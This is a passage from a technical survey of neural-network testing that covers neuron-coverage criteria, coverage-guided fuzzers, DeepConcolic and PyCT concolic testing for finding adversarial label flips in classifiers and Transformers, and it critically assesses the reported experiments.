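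When the permitted changes are a fixed list of substitutes, binary variables can close the gap. The solver gets one for every option at every position, and exactly one per position must equal 1. The word vector is then the sum of the options' vectors, each multiplied by its variable. For "film" and "movie", only (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) remain possible, so the spurious corner disappears. The review with twenty words needs 180 variables. Every solution is now a text that a tester can read and run, but the solver has to branch on words as well as neurons, and with a transformer it still depends on the bounds for attention.

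## Generating tests that cover neurons

A solver looks for a label flip near one seed. Coverage-guided generators build a set of tests, called a suite, that together exercise as much of the network as possible. Some also search for label flips while building the suite, and others check for them only once it is complete.

### From statements to neurons

Software testers routinely measure how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. The example program from the introduction enters a branch only when 2x equals 12, so a suite without x = 6 never runs that branch and can't reveal a bug there. Coverage shows testers which code they have missed and gives them a target for when to stop, though running a statement doesn't prove it correct.

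Developers of aircraft software have to meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) illustrate it in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". If two tests both have b ≠ 0 and c ≠ 4 but only one has a > 3, the decision is true for that test and false for the other, so the first condition alone changes the outcome.

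Statement coverage says little about a neural network, because almost every image goes through the same multiplications and additions. Researchers therefore count neurons:

- **Neuron coverage**, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test in the suite. (The formula printed there has "for all tests", but the text and the algorithm use "at least one".)
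- **Neuron boundary coverage** comes from *DeepGauge*, by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018). Each neuron has a lower bound l and an upper bound h, typically the extremes it reached on the training data. The suite needs one test that takes the neuron's sum above h and one that takes it below l. Coverage is the share of these requirements, two per neuron, that the suite meets.
- **Sign-sign coverage** is Sun and Huang's adaptation of MC/DC. For every pair of neurons i and j in adjacent layers, the suite needs two tests between which i switches on or off, j does too, and all other neurons in i's layer stay as they are. Coverage is the share of pairs for which the suite has such tests.

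On the small network from the previous sections, the seed (0.6, 0.3) switches on h1 but not h2, so neuron coverage with t = 0 is 50%. Adding the input (0.69, 0.39) raises it to 100%. If we treat the score s as a neuron in the next layer, these two inputs also cover the pair (h2, s), because h2 and s both change sign between the inputs while h1 stays on.

The criteria differ greatly in their number of requirements. For two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each, neuron coverage has 200 requirements, boundary coverage has 400 and sign-sign coverage has 10,000. Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, scaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and measured the coverage that unmodified images achieved on ResNet56, a 56-layer image classifier. Coverage was 95%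 at a threshold of 0 and 1.3% at 0.75.

### DeepXplore's joint objective

DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task, and a seed that they all assign to the same class c. The seed needs no label. The tool picks one network j at random, picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and changes the image by gradient ascent to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ1·F_j(x)[c] + λ2·f_n(x),

where the sum runs over all networks k except j. F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that x belongs to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks at class c, the second pushes network j away from it, and the third tries to switch on the neuron.

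After computing the gradient, DeepXplore adjusts it to satisfy the user's rules, such as keeping pixel values between 0 and 255 or changing only part of the image. It then takes a step and runs all the networks again. Once the networks disagree, it adds the image to the suite, updates the coverage record and moves on to the next seed. It stops when coverage reaches the chosen target.

DeepXplore combines coverage and disagreement on the grounds that pursuing coverage alone may cause few errors, while pursuing disagreement alone may keep finding the same error in different forms. The goals also compete, because raising λ2, the weight on coverage, covers more neurons but produces fewer disagreements. A disagreement doesn't reveal which network is wrong, and like any pseudo-oracle, DeepXplore misses errors that all the networks share.

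### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of mutated inputs. Its coverage-guided form, long established for ordinary software, uses coverage to decide which mutants to develop further. *TensorFuzz* (2018) was, as far as its developers knew, the first work to apply it to neural networks. The loop is simple:

1. Choose a seed from a pool.
2. Mutate it, for instance by adding noise or blur.
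3. Run the network on the mutant and record any failure.
4. If the mutant increases coverage, add it to the pool.
5. Repeat until time runs out.

On the small network, suppose the loop starts from (0.6, 0.3) and tries (0.7, 0.35). The class is still A, but h2 is now on, so the loop adds the mutant to the pool. A further small step to (0.75, 0.4) gives s = −0.2 and class B. Tracking coverage made the search keep a useful intermediate point even though the label hadn't changed.

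Coverage doesn't always help. The network also assigns class B to (0.49, 0.41), but h1 is on and h2 is off, as at the seed, so the fuzzer would record the failure but no new coverage. Once (0.7, 0.35) is in the pool, both neurons count as covered, and the fuzzer can't add any later mutants. Finer criteria delay this. K-multisection coverage, also from *DeepGauge*, divides the range of values each neuron took during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

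*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) compares the main tools. DLFuzz uses gradients to mutate images and rewards both newly activated neurons and a changed prediction. TensorFuzz applies random mutations and looks for new internal states. DeepHunter offers several ways to choose seeds, a fixed set of mutations such as noise and blur, and coverage criteria that range from coarse to fine.

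AdapFuzzer uses the same loop but replaces the fixed mutations with a generative network that learns to produce small, realistic-looking changes. It keeps the candidates most similar to the original and returns them to the pool if they increase neuron coverage. A seed gains priority when it yields new coverage or new kinds of failure, and gradually loses it otherwise. Dan and colleagues report that AdapFuzzer finds more adversarial inputs and covers more neurons than earlier fuzzers. Because it also changes how seeds are selected and mutated, these results don't show that the coverage rule caused the improvement.

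### DeepConcolic, step by step

Random mutation may never switch on a particular neuron. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a solver to find an input that does. Its tool, DeepConcolic, takes a single network, a list of coverage requirements and one or more starting images.

The tool first runs the current tests and ranks the unmet requirements. For neuron coverage, it looks for the test and inactive neuron for which the neuron's sum is closest to becoming positive. Typical sums differ in size from layer to layer, so the tool rescales them before comparing them. In the small network, h2 has a sum of −0.1 at (0.6, 0.3). If the suite also contained (0.2, 0.1), where the sum is −0.7, the tool would start from (0.6, 0.3).

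DeepConcolic then flips the chosen neuron in that test's activation pattern and leaves all neurons in earlier layers unchanged. Other neurons in the same layer and those in later layers can be on or off, since they don't affect the chosen one. Fixing the earlier pattern makes the network linear up to the chosen neuron, so a linear program can find the nearest input, by L∞ distance, that switches it on. For h2, that input is (0.65, 0.35), where the sum is exactly 0, which DeepConcolic counts as on.

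DeepConcolic then checks whether the new input lies within a set distance of some input with a known label. If so, it adds the new input to the test suite. Otherwise it tries again, and if it exceeds its computing limit, it records the requirement as failed.

A separate robustness check looks for adversarial examples only after the suite is finished. It compares the class the network gives each test with the class it gives the nearest input of known label. The small network shows how this separation can miss a flip. Neuron coverage reaches 100% at (0.65, 0.35), but s is still 0.2 and the class is still A. The nearest flip is at a distance of 0.083, but the linear program stopped at 0.05 because it was not set up to find a flip.

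L0 distance isn't linear, so DeepConcolic replaces the linear program with a global optimization method when it uses that distance. This method was too slow for sign-sign coverage, so Sun and colleagues left out the combination of L0 distance and sign-sign coverage.

The comparison of DeepConcolic with DeepXplore started from one randomly chosen image. On MNIST, DeepConcolic reached a neuron coverage of 97.60% with L∞ and 95.91% with L0, while DeepXplore reached 81% to 83%, depending on the kind of image change allowed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepConcolic reached 84.98% with L∞ and 98.63% with L0, while DeepXplore reached 78% to 83%. DeepXplore finished in seconds, whereas the experiments allowed DeepConcolic up to twelve hours. The comparison measured only neuron coverage, so it doesn't establish which tool finds more label flips in the same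 time.

For DeepConcolic alone, Sun and colleagues also reported the share of adversarial examples, counting those within an L∞ distance of 0.3 or an L0 distance of 100 pixels:

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | too slow | too slow |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

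For neuron coverage on MNIST, changing the distance measure cut the share of adversarial examples from 13.93% to 0.53%, although coverage was above 95% both times. The stricter criteria weren't consistently better at producing adversarial examples. The results for different criteria aren't quite comparable, because the runs for sign-sign and boundary coverage started from 1,000 images and targeted only some of the neurons.

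These 2018 results on small networks show that a solver can cover neurons that a gradient search leaves inactive, but not whether testers should aim to cover them.

### Does higher coverage mean more failures?

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li and colleagues (2019) argued that earlier tools had credited coverage for adversarial inputs that they found by searching for them directly. Fine-grained criteria divide the space of neuron values into many cells. In a preliminary exploration, they found adversarial examples throughout these cells, while natural images were very sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial inputs will therefore find them almost anywhere, whether or not it also increases coverage. DeepXplore is such a tool, since two of the three terms in its objective reward disagreement between models.

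Harel-Canada and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale. They modified two standard gradient attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, by adding a term that spreads a layer's activity more evenly over its neurons, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each for six image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They then calculated the correlation between the suites' coverage and their attack success rates for each network, attack and coverage threshold.

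That gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive ones came from the same network and the same attack, at neighbouring thresholds. Results were better for ResNet56, where five of the eight correlations lay between 0.5 and 0.6, but a tester couldn't know in advance whether their own network would give similar results.

As the weight of the coverage term rose from 0 to 100,000, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Raising coverage also skewed predictions toward one digit. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit, all of which the classifier got right, and raised their coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the predictions were "8". Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making an image look more like an 8 to the network is an easy way to gain coverage. The same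 study found that higher coverage tended to make images less natural.

Some of the fall from 65% to 35% is what one would expect from any second goal, because an optimizer with a limited budget has to trade one goal against the other. It would be fairer to ask what coverage achieves by itself. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, ran an attack that only maximizes coverage. They used a smooth measure of how evenly each neuron's values spread over its range, since gradients can't optimize a yes-or-no count. These are the results for a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier:

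| Change to the images | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Random noise | 80% |
| Maximize coverage | 81% |
| PGD | 13% |
| PGD plus coverage | 79% |

Maximizing coverage did no better than random noise. Adding a coverage term to PGD ruined a very effective attack, although the term had a weight of 100, and a smaller weight would presumably have done less damage. This is the clearest result against maximizing coverage when the goal is to flip labels.

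In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues found that coverage-guided generation was less effective than gradient-based methods, according to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

### What defenders of coverage reply

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they don't call it useless. They point out that studies of ordinary software have also found cases where code coverage doesn't correlate with the number of defects found.

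A more basic reply is that coverage was never meant to measure how many failures a suite finds. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a suite of only unusual cases may expose many faults and still have low coverage. A tester also wants to know that the classifier handles ordinary inputs, and adversarial examples provide little evidence of that. This is a good argument for measuring the coverage of an existing suite. It doesn't justify a generator that uses its budget to activate neurons, because its users do expect it to find failures.

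Other researchers have looked for better coverage measures. Surprise coverage compares the neuron values of each test with those from the training data, divides the range of differences into intervals, and counts how many intervals the test suite reaches. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) separates measures of this kind from "structural" ones that count neurons, and finds that the two kinds complement each other.

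Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023, measures how widely the neurons' values vary across the suite and how strongly neurons in a layer vary together, without using thresholds. In their experiments, it did better than earlier criteria at both rating suites and guiding a fuzzer.

Kim and colleagues found several problems with NLC. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger suite can get a lower score. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the score is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests count, but 100 if 10 and −10 come first. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, the score for the same images varied by up to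 10.42%. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, although NLC is supposed to reflect every layer.

Kim and colleagues also questioned how Yuan and colleagues had decided which test suites were good. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that images with adversarial changes too weak to flip the label were worse at revealing faults than the original test images. Kim and colleagues checked this on 101 mutants, which are copies of a classifier into which a tool has inserted mistakes that developers typically make. The original images exposed 44 mutants and the changed images 46. This difference is too small to show that the changed images are better, but it undermines the assumed ranking. Kim and colleagues did not dispute the design of the fuzzing experiments, so NLC may still be useful for guiding a generator.

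Evidence from other studies is no firmer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, reports results where surprise coverage rose with the number of errors detected, but coverage measured from neuron outputs did not. In another study, some coverage measures did track failures, but the correlations were not consistent across datasets and suite sizes. A third found that the number of planted faults, or mutants, a suite exposed was more sensitive to errors than either neuron coverage or surprise adequacy, the measure behind surprise coverage. This is a reason to rate a suite by how many planted faults it exposes, although planted faults may not resemble real ones.

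Neuron coverage is still a common measure. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) evaluates its generator by neuron coverage and two variants, one for the most active neurons in each layer and one for the neurons most important to the decision. It also reports the number of different wrong classes among the failures, which is a crude measure but at least describes failures the tests produced.

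## Concolic testing along the branches of the model's code

PyCT is a concolic tester for Python programs that Yu-Fang Chen, Fang Yu and three colleagues presented in 2021. Yu's group at National Chengchi University in Taipei has since extended it to neural networks. The classifier must be written in plain Python. PyCT checks the label after every run and stops as soon as the predicted class changes, whereas DeepConcolic picks a neuron to switch on and checks for label flips only once its test suite is complete.

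### Numbers that carry formulas

PyCT replaces a chosen input value with a pair consisting of a number and a formula. In the small network, x1 is fixed at 0.6 and x2 starts as the pair (0.3, x2). Python lets programmers redefine what "+" or "<" does for a new type of value, so each calculation can update both halves. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 becomes (−0.1, x2 − 0.4). When the code reaches an if-statement, the number determines which branch the run takes, and PyCT records the condition on the formula.

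After a run that satisfies the conditions c1, c2, …, cm, PyCT takes each position i and adds the formula c1 ∧ … ∧ c(i−1) ∧ ¬ci to a list of pending formulas. It solves these one at a time and runs the classifier on each solution, which adds new formulas to the list. It stops when it finds an input that changes the predicted label, has no formulas left or runs out of time.

The pairs last only while ordinary Python code handles them. *ConcoLixir* (2026), a paper on concolic testers for Python, reports that external functions often accept such a pair but return a plain number. The solver then has no formula for later branches that depend on the result. Neural networks normally run in libraries such as Keras and NumPy, so Yu's group rewrote each type of layer with lists, loops and if-statements. This makes the branches visible but every run of the classifier much slower.

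### From the seed's path to its neighbours

On the small network, let x2 vary by at most 0.2 from its seed value of 0.3, so that it stays between 0.1 and 0.5. With x1 fixed at 0.6, the first run records three conditions: 0.6 − x2 ≥ 0 (h1 is on), x2 − 0.4 < 0 (h2 is off), and 0.5 − x2 > 0 (the score is positive, so the class is A). Negating them one at a time gives three pending formulas:

- x2 > 0.6, which is outside the budget
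- x2 ≤ 0.6 and x2 ≥ 0.4, which has solutions
- x2 ≤ 0.6, x2 < 0.4 and x2 ≥ 0.5, which is a contradiction

The contradiction proves that no input on the seed's own path flips the label. That leaves the second formula, for which the solver may return x2 = 0.41. Now h2 is on and the score has a different formula, but the class is still A. The second run ends with a new final comparison, 1.7 − 4·x2 > 0. Negating it requires x2 ≥ 0.425, and the solver may return 0.43:

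| Run | x2 | h1 | h2 | Formula for s | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 − x2 | 0.2 | A |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.7 − 4·x2 | 0.06 | A |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.7 − 4·x2 | −0.02 | B |

The number of runs needed depends partly on which solution the solver happens to return. Every value from 0.4 to 0.5 satisfies the second formula, and if the solver had returned 0.45, the second run would already have flipped the label. PyCT also doesn't search for the smallest change, since it accepts any solution.

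The third run was possible only because the small network's code compares the score with 0 in an if-statement. Without that comparison, PyCT would have run out of formulas after x2 = 0.41. *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) works through an example in which the last layer is a softmax without branches, so PyCT's formulas don't constrain the class. The solver finds inputs that follow new paths, and a flip occurs only if one of them happens to have a different class. A verifier always includes the flip among its constraints, so it doesn't depend on chance in this way.

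### Branches for curved functions

A ReLU is already an if-statement, and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, consists of comparisons. Tanh and sigmoid have no branches to negate, so Yu and colleagues added some. Their tanh checks whether its input u is 0, at least 3, or at most −3, and then returns the same expression in every case. The checks leave the output unchanged but make the solver look for inputs for which the neuron outputs 0 or is close to its limits of 1 and −1.

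Both functions rely on the exponential, which the solver can't handle. The group's version of exp(u) uses 1/exp(−u) if u is negative and exp(u/2)·exp(u/2) if u is greater than 1, so that it only ever has to evaluate values between 0 and 1. There it records the condition

1 + u < e^u < 1 + 2u,

in which e^u is the number from the current run and u on either side is still a formula. PyCT then continues with the plain number. For u = 0.948, e^u is about 2.58, so the condition holds for u between 0.79 and 1.58. Negating it, together with the earlier requirement that u is at most 1, sends the next run to an input for which u is 0.79 or less.

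In the worked example, a small recurrent network takes two rows of numbers as input, and PyCT may change one number, x, which starts at −0.8. The sum entering the first tanh is 1.028 + 0.1·x. Negating the check for 0 requires the sum to be 0, which gives x = −10.28. With this input, the classifier's confidence in its original class falls from 68% to 55%. This isn't enough to change the predicted class, so PyCT moves on to the next formula.

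Because the formula ends at the exponential, PyCT can't trace how a tanh neuron's output affects later branches. In a ReLU network, the formulas remain exact to the last layer.

### Choosing which pixels to free

Each additional free pixel makes the formulas longer, so PyCT has to choose a few. Yu and colleagues rank the pixels by SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values, which divide a classifier's output among its inputs. A pixel's SHAP value is roughly the average change in the output when that pixel comes from the seed instead of a background image. PyCT frees the pixels that contribute most to the predicted class.

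The experiments used the first 100 MNIST test images and four tiny classifiers. PyCT first tried changing one pixel, then 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels for the images whose label had not yet flipped. Each attempt could take up to half an hour for the two convolutional networks (CNNs) and up to an hour for the recurrent network and the LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory. The table gives the share of images whose label flipped. "Oldest first" and "newest first" refer to the order in which PyCT solved the pending formulas.

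| Model | Weights | 1 pixel, SHAP, oldest first | Up to 32, SHAP, oldest first | Up to 32, random pixels, oldest first | Up to 32, SHAP, newest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 678 | 4% | 53% | 6% | 87% |
| Larger CNN | 2,418 | 1% | 73% | 3% | 59% |
| Recurrent | 2,282 | 1% | 62% | 12% | 9% |
| LSTM | 3,050 | 1% | 60% | 2% | 4% |

The choice of pixels made a very large difference on all four models. The order of solving also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Yu and colleagues recommend solving the newest formula first for CNNs, although this did worse on the larger CNN. They suspect that the half-hour limit was too short, since the number of flips was still growing when it ended.

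PyCT did much better on an LSTM with 939 weights that classified 20-day windows of Microsoft's share price as "buy", "sell" or neither. Changing one value flipped the model's classification for 83% of 502 windows, and changing up to eight flipped it for 97%. But the correct labels come from a simple rule that assigns "sell" after three consecutive days of rising prices, for example. Changing one price can break such a run and change the correct label, so some of the flipped classifications may be correct.

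Yu and colleagues also compared PyCT with DeepConcolic on 1,000 MNIST images. On the small CNN, PyCT flipped 71% by changing up to 32 pixels, while DeepConcolic flipped 7%. PyCT took 317 seconds per flip and DeepConcolic took 5. But DeepConcolic was limited by L∞ distance and PyCT by number of pixels, and the result depends heavily on the type of limit. In *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, Hong, Wang and colleagues ran DeepConcolic with both distances on a CNN of the same design. It flipped 1 of 100 images under L∞ and 94 under L0, though the L0 images were visibly damaged. PyCT flipped 39 by changing at most eight pixels. The differences mostly reflect the limits used, so they don't show which tool is better.

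Letting only a few inputs vary makes particular sense when each input has its own meaning. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* adapts PyCT to search for discriminatory decisions. For certain types of network, its tool, PyFair, can also prove that there are none.

### Film reviews as lists of numbers

One of the 2024 experiments tested an LSTM with 53,301 weights that classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers converted each review into 500 vectors of 32 numbers and let PyCT change up to eight of these 16,000 numbers, rather than the words themselves. PyCT found no change that flipped the classification within an hour per attempt. Even if it had, the changed vector would probably not have matched any word. This embedding gap also affects verifiers.

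The main obstacle was how long the model took to run. Yu and colleagues gave PyCT 12 hours for each of seven reviews. A single run of the classifier took 890 seconds on average with one free number and 20,798 seconds, almost six hours, with ten. With 100, no run finished for any of the reviews. The later experiments with Transformers used only images, so PyCT has yet to produce an adversarial text.

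### Attention as scalar code

Transformers were harder to support because their attention layers multiply input-dependent values by each other and then apply a softmax. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, which they revised in 2026, rewrote these layers as loops over single numbers. For each pair of positions t and u in the input, the code multiplies the query vector of t by the key vector of u, adds up the products and divides by a constant:

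S[t, u] = Σ_j Q[t, j]·K[u, j] / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. After the softmax, the layer uses the resulting weights to average a third set of vectors, the values.

The softmax calculation has no obvious if-statement, but the standard way to prevent overflow adds one. Exponentials of large numbers overflow, so programs subtract the largest score in a row from every score in it before applying the softmax, which leaves the weights unchanged. To find the largest score, the code goes through the row and checks whether each score exceeds the largest so far. Most of the branches that PyCT can negate in an attention layer come from these checks.

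Hong and colleagues give an example with two input positions, holding the numbers 2 and 1. PyCT frees the first and calls it v. Leaving out the common factor 1/√2, the scores are:

| | Score for position 1 | Score for position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 (27 at v = 2) | 6v + 6 (18 at v = 2) |
| Row 2 | 6v + 6 (18 at v = 2) | 12 |

The first score is the largest in both rows. Making the second score larger in row 1 requires 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3, which holds for v between −1 and 1. In row 2 it requires 12 > 6v + 6, so v has to be less than 1. For row 2 the solver may return v = −3, and in this toy classifier that changes the class from 9 to 8. (In the experiments, input values had to stay between 0 and 1.)

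The softmax still needs exponentials. Here PyCT drops the formulas and calculates with the current numbers, so the attention weights become constants. At v = 2 the weights in row 1 are 0.998 and 0.002. The values for the two positions are v + 1 and 2 in their first coordinate, so PyCT records the layer's first output as

0.998·(v + 1) + 0.002·2 = 0.998·v + 1.002.

The recorded formula is accurate near v = 2 but can be far off elsewhere. At v = 0, the scores in row 1 are 3/√2 and 6/√2, which give weights of about 0.11 and 0.89 and an output of 1.89, while the recorded formula gives 1.00. Conditions in later layers that depend on this output can therefore be wrong, so an input may take a different path from the one the solver predicted.

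PyCT reports a flip only after running the original model on the new input, so these errors can't produce false flips. PyCT can still miss real flips because of them, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge in the early version of their work. Because of these errors, a formula without a solution also proves nothing about the real Transformer.

### Which branch to solve first

Even a small Transformer produces thousands of pending formulas, and formulas from late layers include every earlier condition. Some formulas exceeded a gigabyte in the early experiments. The 2025 method therefore uses SHAP values a second time, to decide which formulas to solve first.

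It calculates these values for neurons inside the network. For a layer with d neurons, the rest of the network serves as the function to explain. Let v(U) be its average output when the neurons in a set U keep the values they have for the seed and the others take their values from background images. The SHAP value of neuron j is

Σ_U [|U|!·(d − |U| − 1)! / d!]·(v(U ∪ {j}) − v(U)),

where the sum runs over all sets U of other neurons. There are 2^(d−1) such sets, so the software estimates the sum. A neuron's influence is the average absolute SHAP value over all the class scores. For models with connections that skip layers, Hong and colleagues substitute a cheaper measure, the gradient of the top class score times the neuron's difference from its background average. A branch's influence is the average over the neurons that depend on it.

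If the rest of the network is linear, the sum reduces to the neuron's weight times the difference between its value and its background average. In the small network, s = h1 − 3·h2 − 0.1, and the seed gives h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0. If the only background input is (0.69, 0.39), which gives h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.08, the influence of h1 is 0 and that of h2 is 0.24, so PyCT would correctly try the branch of h2 first. Changing only the background input to (0.2, 0.1), which gives h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0, reverses the ranking, with an influence of 0.2 for h1 and 0 for h2. In the experiments, the background consisted of 30 test images, three from each class.

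PyCT then combines the influence of a branch with L, the number of conditions before it:

priority = (1 − α)·log10(influence + 10⁻¹²) − α·log10(L + 1)

At α = 0 the priority depends only on influence, and at α = 1 only on path length. For example, one branch might have influence 0.1 after 99 conditions and another influence 0.01 after 9. At α = 0 their priorities are −1 and −2, so PyCT solves the more influential one first. They tie at α = 0.5. At α = 0.6 their priorities are −1.6 and −1.4, so PyCT solves the one with the shorter path first.

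The early version ranked branches by influence alone. On the small CNN, with up to eight free pixels, this order flipped 39 images, compared with 15 when PyCT solved the oldest formula first. On a one-layer Transformer for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it flipped 67 images, compared with 65 for oldest first. On a two-layer Transformer it flipped fewer images than oldest first, with 8 and 7 in two variants designed to avoid huge formulas, compared with 11. The penalty for long paths is a response to this problem.

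Hong and colleagues then varied α on a two-layer Transformer for CIFAR-10, with one free input value and up to 1,800 seconds for each of 100 images:

| Order | Flips | Median time, all images | Median time, flips only | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 56 | 468 s | not given | 746 |
| α = 0 (influence only) | 40 | 1,800 s | 74 s | 1,029 |
| α = 0.2 | 53 | 463 s | 39 s | 804 |
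| α = 0.4 | 58 | 232 s | 37 s | 456 |
| α = 0.6 | 60 | 230 s | 38 s | 285 |
| α = 0.8 | 60 | 268 s | 37 s | 256 |
| α = 1 (path length only) | 60 | 239 s | 38 s | 258 |

On this model, almost all of the gain in flips and speed comes from solving short formulas first. With α = 0.6, the setting they choose, the number of flips rises from 56 to 60 and the median time halves to 230 seconds. They attribute both improvements to SHAP ordering, but ignoring SHAP also gives 60 flips, with a median of 239 seconds. Using only SHAP gives 40 flips, fewer than the oldest-first order.

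The halved median is also less impressive than it sounds. If 60 of 100 images flip, the median over all images falls among the slowest flips, so a few more successes can shift it a lot. The typical successful run took about 38 seconds at every α from 0.2 upward. The times also exclude the SHAP calculation, which Hong and colleagues did not log and which the ordering doesn't need at α = 1.

SHAP may still be very useful for choosing which input value to change. All the runs in this table used a value chosen with SHAP, and the 2024 results on random pixels suggest that the runs would have done much worse without it.

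### PyCT against differential evolution

The main experiment compared PyCT with differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate changes using only the model's outputs. It covered five CIFAR-10 classifiers: three Transformers with 108,000 to 397,000 weights, and two convolutional networks, ResNet18 (11 million weights) and VGG16 (15 million). Each tool had 900 seconds for each of the first 100 test images. PyCT could change one input value (one colour channel of one pixel) to anything between 0 and 1. Any change in the predicted class counted as a success.

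| Classifier | Both flip | Only PyCT | Only differential evolution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 1 | 45 | 3 | 51 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 7 | 47 | 1 | 45 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 5 | 35 | 4 | 56 |
| ResNet18 | 20 | 65 | 1 | 14 |
| VGG16 | 31 | 44 | 2 | 23 |
| Total | 64 | 236 | 11 | 189 |

PyCT flipped 300 of the 500 cases (60%), and differential evolution flipped 75 (15%). Because both tools worked on the same images, Hong and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where exactly one tool succeeds. Of these 247 cases, PyCT succeeded on 236 and differential evolution on 11. If the tools were equally good, each would be expected to succeed on about half, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵⁶.

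This number is too small, because the test treats the 500 cases as independent although the same 100 images recur for every model. The error makes no practical difference, since even on the Transformer with eight blocks, where the gap was smallest, a split as uneven as 35 to 4 would occur by chance only about three times in ten million. PyCT clearly beat this baseline, but how much that means depends on how good the baseline was and whether it had the same task.

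### Was the baseline strong enough?

Differential evolution stopped making progress well before the 900-second limit. Hong and colleagues explain that it had either reached its query limit or got stuck, and that more time didn't necessarily lead to new queries or restarts. The average runtimes support this. If each failure counts as 900 seconds, as the figures suggest, its successes took about 1 second on average on VGG16 and 4 seconds on ResNet18. PyCT's successes on ResNet18 took about 430 seconds. A version that restarted from a new random population whenever it got stuck would have had time for many more attempts, so the 15% probably underestimates what the method can do.

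It is also unclear whether the two tools could change the same values. PyCT could change only one value, which SHAP had selected with full access to the model. Hong and colleagues describe the baseline as optimizing "a perturbation vector with low dimension" under the same one-pixel limit, but they don't specify which values that vector controls. If the baseline could choose any pixel and change all three colours, it had more possible flips but had to find the right pixel without help. Part of PyCT's lead could then come from SHAP's choice of position rather than from the solver.

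To test whether the choice of position is enough, Hong and colleagues assigned random values to the position that SHAP had chosen on the two-layer Transformer. This changed the predicted label in only 1 to 5% of 100 tests, compared with 54% for PyCT in the main comparison, so position alone is not enough. But the paper doesn't report how many random values they tried per image, and the comparison means little if it was only one or a few.

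Exhaustive search would be a much stronger baseline and simple to run. Once the position is fixed, PyCT searches for a single number between 0 and 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so 256 queries would test every value the file can hold. A solver could still find flips between those levels, but saving the image would remove them. Testing every level of all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would take 786,432 queries. At 1,000 queries per second, that is about 13 minutes, slightly less than the 15 minutes each tool had. The search would also show how many of the 189 cases that neither tool solved have any flip.

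The comparison also omits gradient search, which was enough to find most of the flips in the 2026 verification competition. PyCT needs white-box access, so the natural comparison is with other methods that use the model's weights, which differential evolution can't do. Verifiers would be worth including as well.

The success rates of 60% and 15% are also a poor measure of how often these classifiers make mistakes under attack. Hong and colleagues kept images that the model already misclassified, so a change from a wrong class to the correct one counts as a success. They don't report the accuracy of the five models, so we can't tell how many such cases there are. They tested both tools on the same images, so this affects the rates more than the comparison between the tools. They also tuned some of PyCT's settings by experiment and chose a separate limit on the size of its formulas for each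 family of models.

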